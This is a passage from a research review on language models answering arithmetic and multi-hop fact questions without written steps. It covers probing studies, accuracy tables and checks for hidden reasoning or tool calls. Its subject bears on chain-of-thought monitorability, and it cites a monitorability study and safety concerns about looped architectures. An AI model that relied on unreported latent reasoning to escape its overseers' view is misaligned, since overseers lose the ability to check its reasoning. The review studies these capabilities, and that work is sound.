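Lin and colleagues infer that large models probably rely on shortcuts too. The models must be doing more than number chaining, which would get nearly every problem with a subtracted variable wrong. The fall in accuracy could also occur if a model worked through the steps in order but made a mistake half the time when it had to subtract a variable. Starting from 94%, it would score 47% with one such step and about 24% with two, which is close to GPT-4o's results in forward order.

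The wrong answers could help distinguish these explanations. If a = 2 + 3, b = a + 1 and c = 10 − b, then c is 4. Number chaining gives 2 + 3 + 1 + 10 = 16, or 2 + 3 + 1 − 10 = −4 if the minus sign attaches to the 10. A model that chains numbers should make these mistakes often, but Lin and colleagues did not report which wrong answers the models gave. They also did not examine the hidden states of Llama or Qwen, although the weights of both are public.

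### Probing Qwen for intermediate results

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, did look inside Qwen2.5-72B. With its letters changed to match the earlier examples, a typical problem was

a = 8, b = a − 5, c = b + 2, d = c + 5, e = d − 1, e?

Yu counts the given value of a as the first step, so this five-step problem needs four calculations. The values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. For each layer and each step, Yu trained a probe on the last token of 1,600 prompts, then tested it on 400 more.

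The probes could read the first value and the final answer in the later layers. They could hardly detect the values in between, especially in longer problems, even though Qwen got 65.2% of the five-step problems right. Yu suspects that the model guesses the answer from experience instead of working it out.

The probe results are too limited to support that conclusion. Yu examined only one position, and in Lin and colleagues' network for ordered sums, the intermediate values were at the ends of the equations. Qwen could have calculated b, c and d at earlier tokens and needed only the last result at the end of the prompt. The method may also have missed a faint signal, because Yu averaged each pair of neighbouring layers and ran the model with its weights compressed to four bits. The values may still exist at other positions or in a form these probes could not detect.

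Qwen may also have had no need for the intermediate values. Yu's problems never subtract a variable, so number chaining always solves them.

However, pure number chaining should work equally well in any order, and reversing the equations made Qwen much less accurate:

| Model and order | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, forward | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reverse | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% |
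| Internalized Mistral 7B, forward | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Internalized Mistral 7B, reverse | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

One explanation is that Qwen updates a running value as it reads each equation, which works only if the equations are listed in the order they must be calculated. Probes at the end of each equation could test this.

Deng and colleagues trained the Mistral model on word problems by stepwise internalization. Its intermediate values did appear at the last token, one after another in successive layers. The second value began to appear at about layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and at about layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems the last two values never appeared, and accuracy was about the same as guessing among the 20 possible answers. The model seems to compute step by step and run out of layers on longer problems, although Yu did not use patching to check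 that it depends on these values.

Working in steps evidently did not make the Mistral model more robust to changes in the form of the problem. Dividing every number by ten reduced its accuracy on three-step problems from 78.2% to 10.0%, while Qwen's fell from 99.8% to 90.1%.

### Arithmetic in newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the subtrahend test on newer models. *Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, which appeared by April 2026, has the closest results. In it, the accuracy of direct answers falls to 50% at about 5.2 operations for Claude Opus 4.5, 3.8 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 3.1 for GPT-4.1. A repeat could now use longer problems, since Lin and colleagues kept to three steps only because four were too hard for the models of 2024.

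Small open models still can do very little arithmetic without written steps. In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, reported these scores for two models from 2024:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | With written steps | Qwen2.5 7B, direct | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
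| Multi-step arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |

Researchers raised Llama's average over 25 tasks from 46% to 85% by changing one hidden state at the end of the direct prompt. This is only weak evidence that the model could already solve the problems in a single pass, because the method gives it a lot of help. The researchers built a separate change for each question from the model's written reasoning, and used the correct answer to select which hidden states to favour. A single change for a whole task brought no improvement. The altered model also wrote about 19 tokens on average, including short intermediate steps when a question needed calculation.

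### Chaining facts from memory

Large models also have trouble combining facts that they learned separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after being taught invented facts, could not combine two of them without written steps, but could sometimes combine one with a real fact. The failure with two invented facts resembles the failure on isolated facts in small networks. Real facts may be easier to use because they appear in many contexts during pretraining, so a model might store them in more than one place.

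Tests that use only real facts can instead make a model look better than it is, because the model may link the start of a chain directly to its end if the two often appear together in text. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which accuracy fell to roughly a third once the researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tried to avoid this by joining unrelated facts. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The test, published in January 2026, included runs with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300:

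| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. No model did much better than chance on four.

Missing knowledge explains few of these failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It got 99.7% of the single lookups right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. As in the small networks, chaining facts from the prompt seems much easier than chaining facts from the weights.

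In another comparison, two models did much worse when one lookup depended on the result of another. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when it had to add two recalled numbers that it could look up at the same time, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. It scored only 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The second set left out questions about atomic numbers, so the two sets are not perfectly matched, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

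### A large improvement in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The most useful questions form a series. The simplest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name Belgrade's airport bears. Each later version replaces a name with a description, which adds another lookup:

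| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 of Subramani's prompts. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per prompt, and the four questions in the table share one answer, but the difference between the models is too large to be chance. The steady fall in Astra's accuracy suggests that each extra lookup makes an error more likely, and that Astra was not just guessing the same element every time.

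Astra reportedly has an unusual design, a looped transformer (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). Subramani suggests that this gives the model several chances to retrieve stored facts, which would fit Kohli and colleagues' results with small looped networks. According to Subramani, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. OpenAI's own November study (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*) found that direct answers improve both with some architecture changes and as models get better at predicting text. Astra and Sol may differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

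Other researchers have measured what models can answer directly by how long the problems would take a person. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take people about 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the figure at 30 minutes for mathematics. These times can't be converted into a number of successive steps. Subramani thinks the questions Astra gets wrong would take a person who knew the relevant facts less than two minutes.

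### Did the models really answer directly?

A model could score high on any of these tests by writing out its steps, so Lin and colleagues discarded every response that contained visible steps and calculated accuracy from the rest. This could bias the scores if a model writes steps more often on certain problems. They do not say how many responses they discarded.

Newer models can also reason in text that the user never sees. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn this off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, limited the output to 20 tokens and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. The service that ran the model might still have failed to report some reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the results at a little under 10%, partly because Gemini still failed on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

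OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for Astra and Sol on all 540 attempts per model. Outsiders cannot verify that count or easily detect a hidden call to a calculator or search engine. Astra's mistakes make hidden reasoning and hidden tool calls unlikely, since either should have improved its results on the harder questions.

Training data is harder to check, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have trained their models on similar artificial problems, which would raise the scores. Subramani made up many of the Astra questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers, but it may still have been trained to answer similar questions directly.
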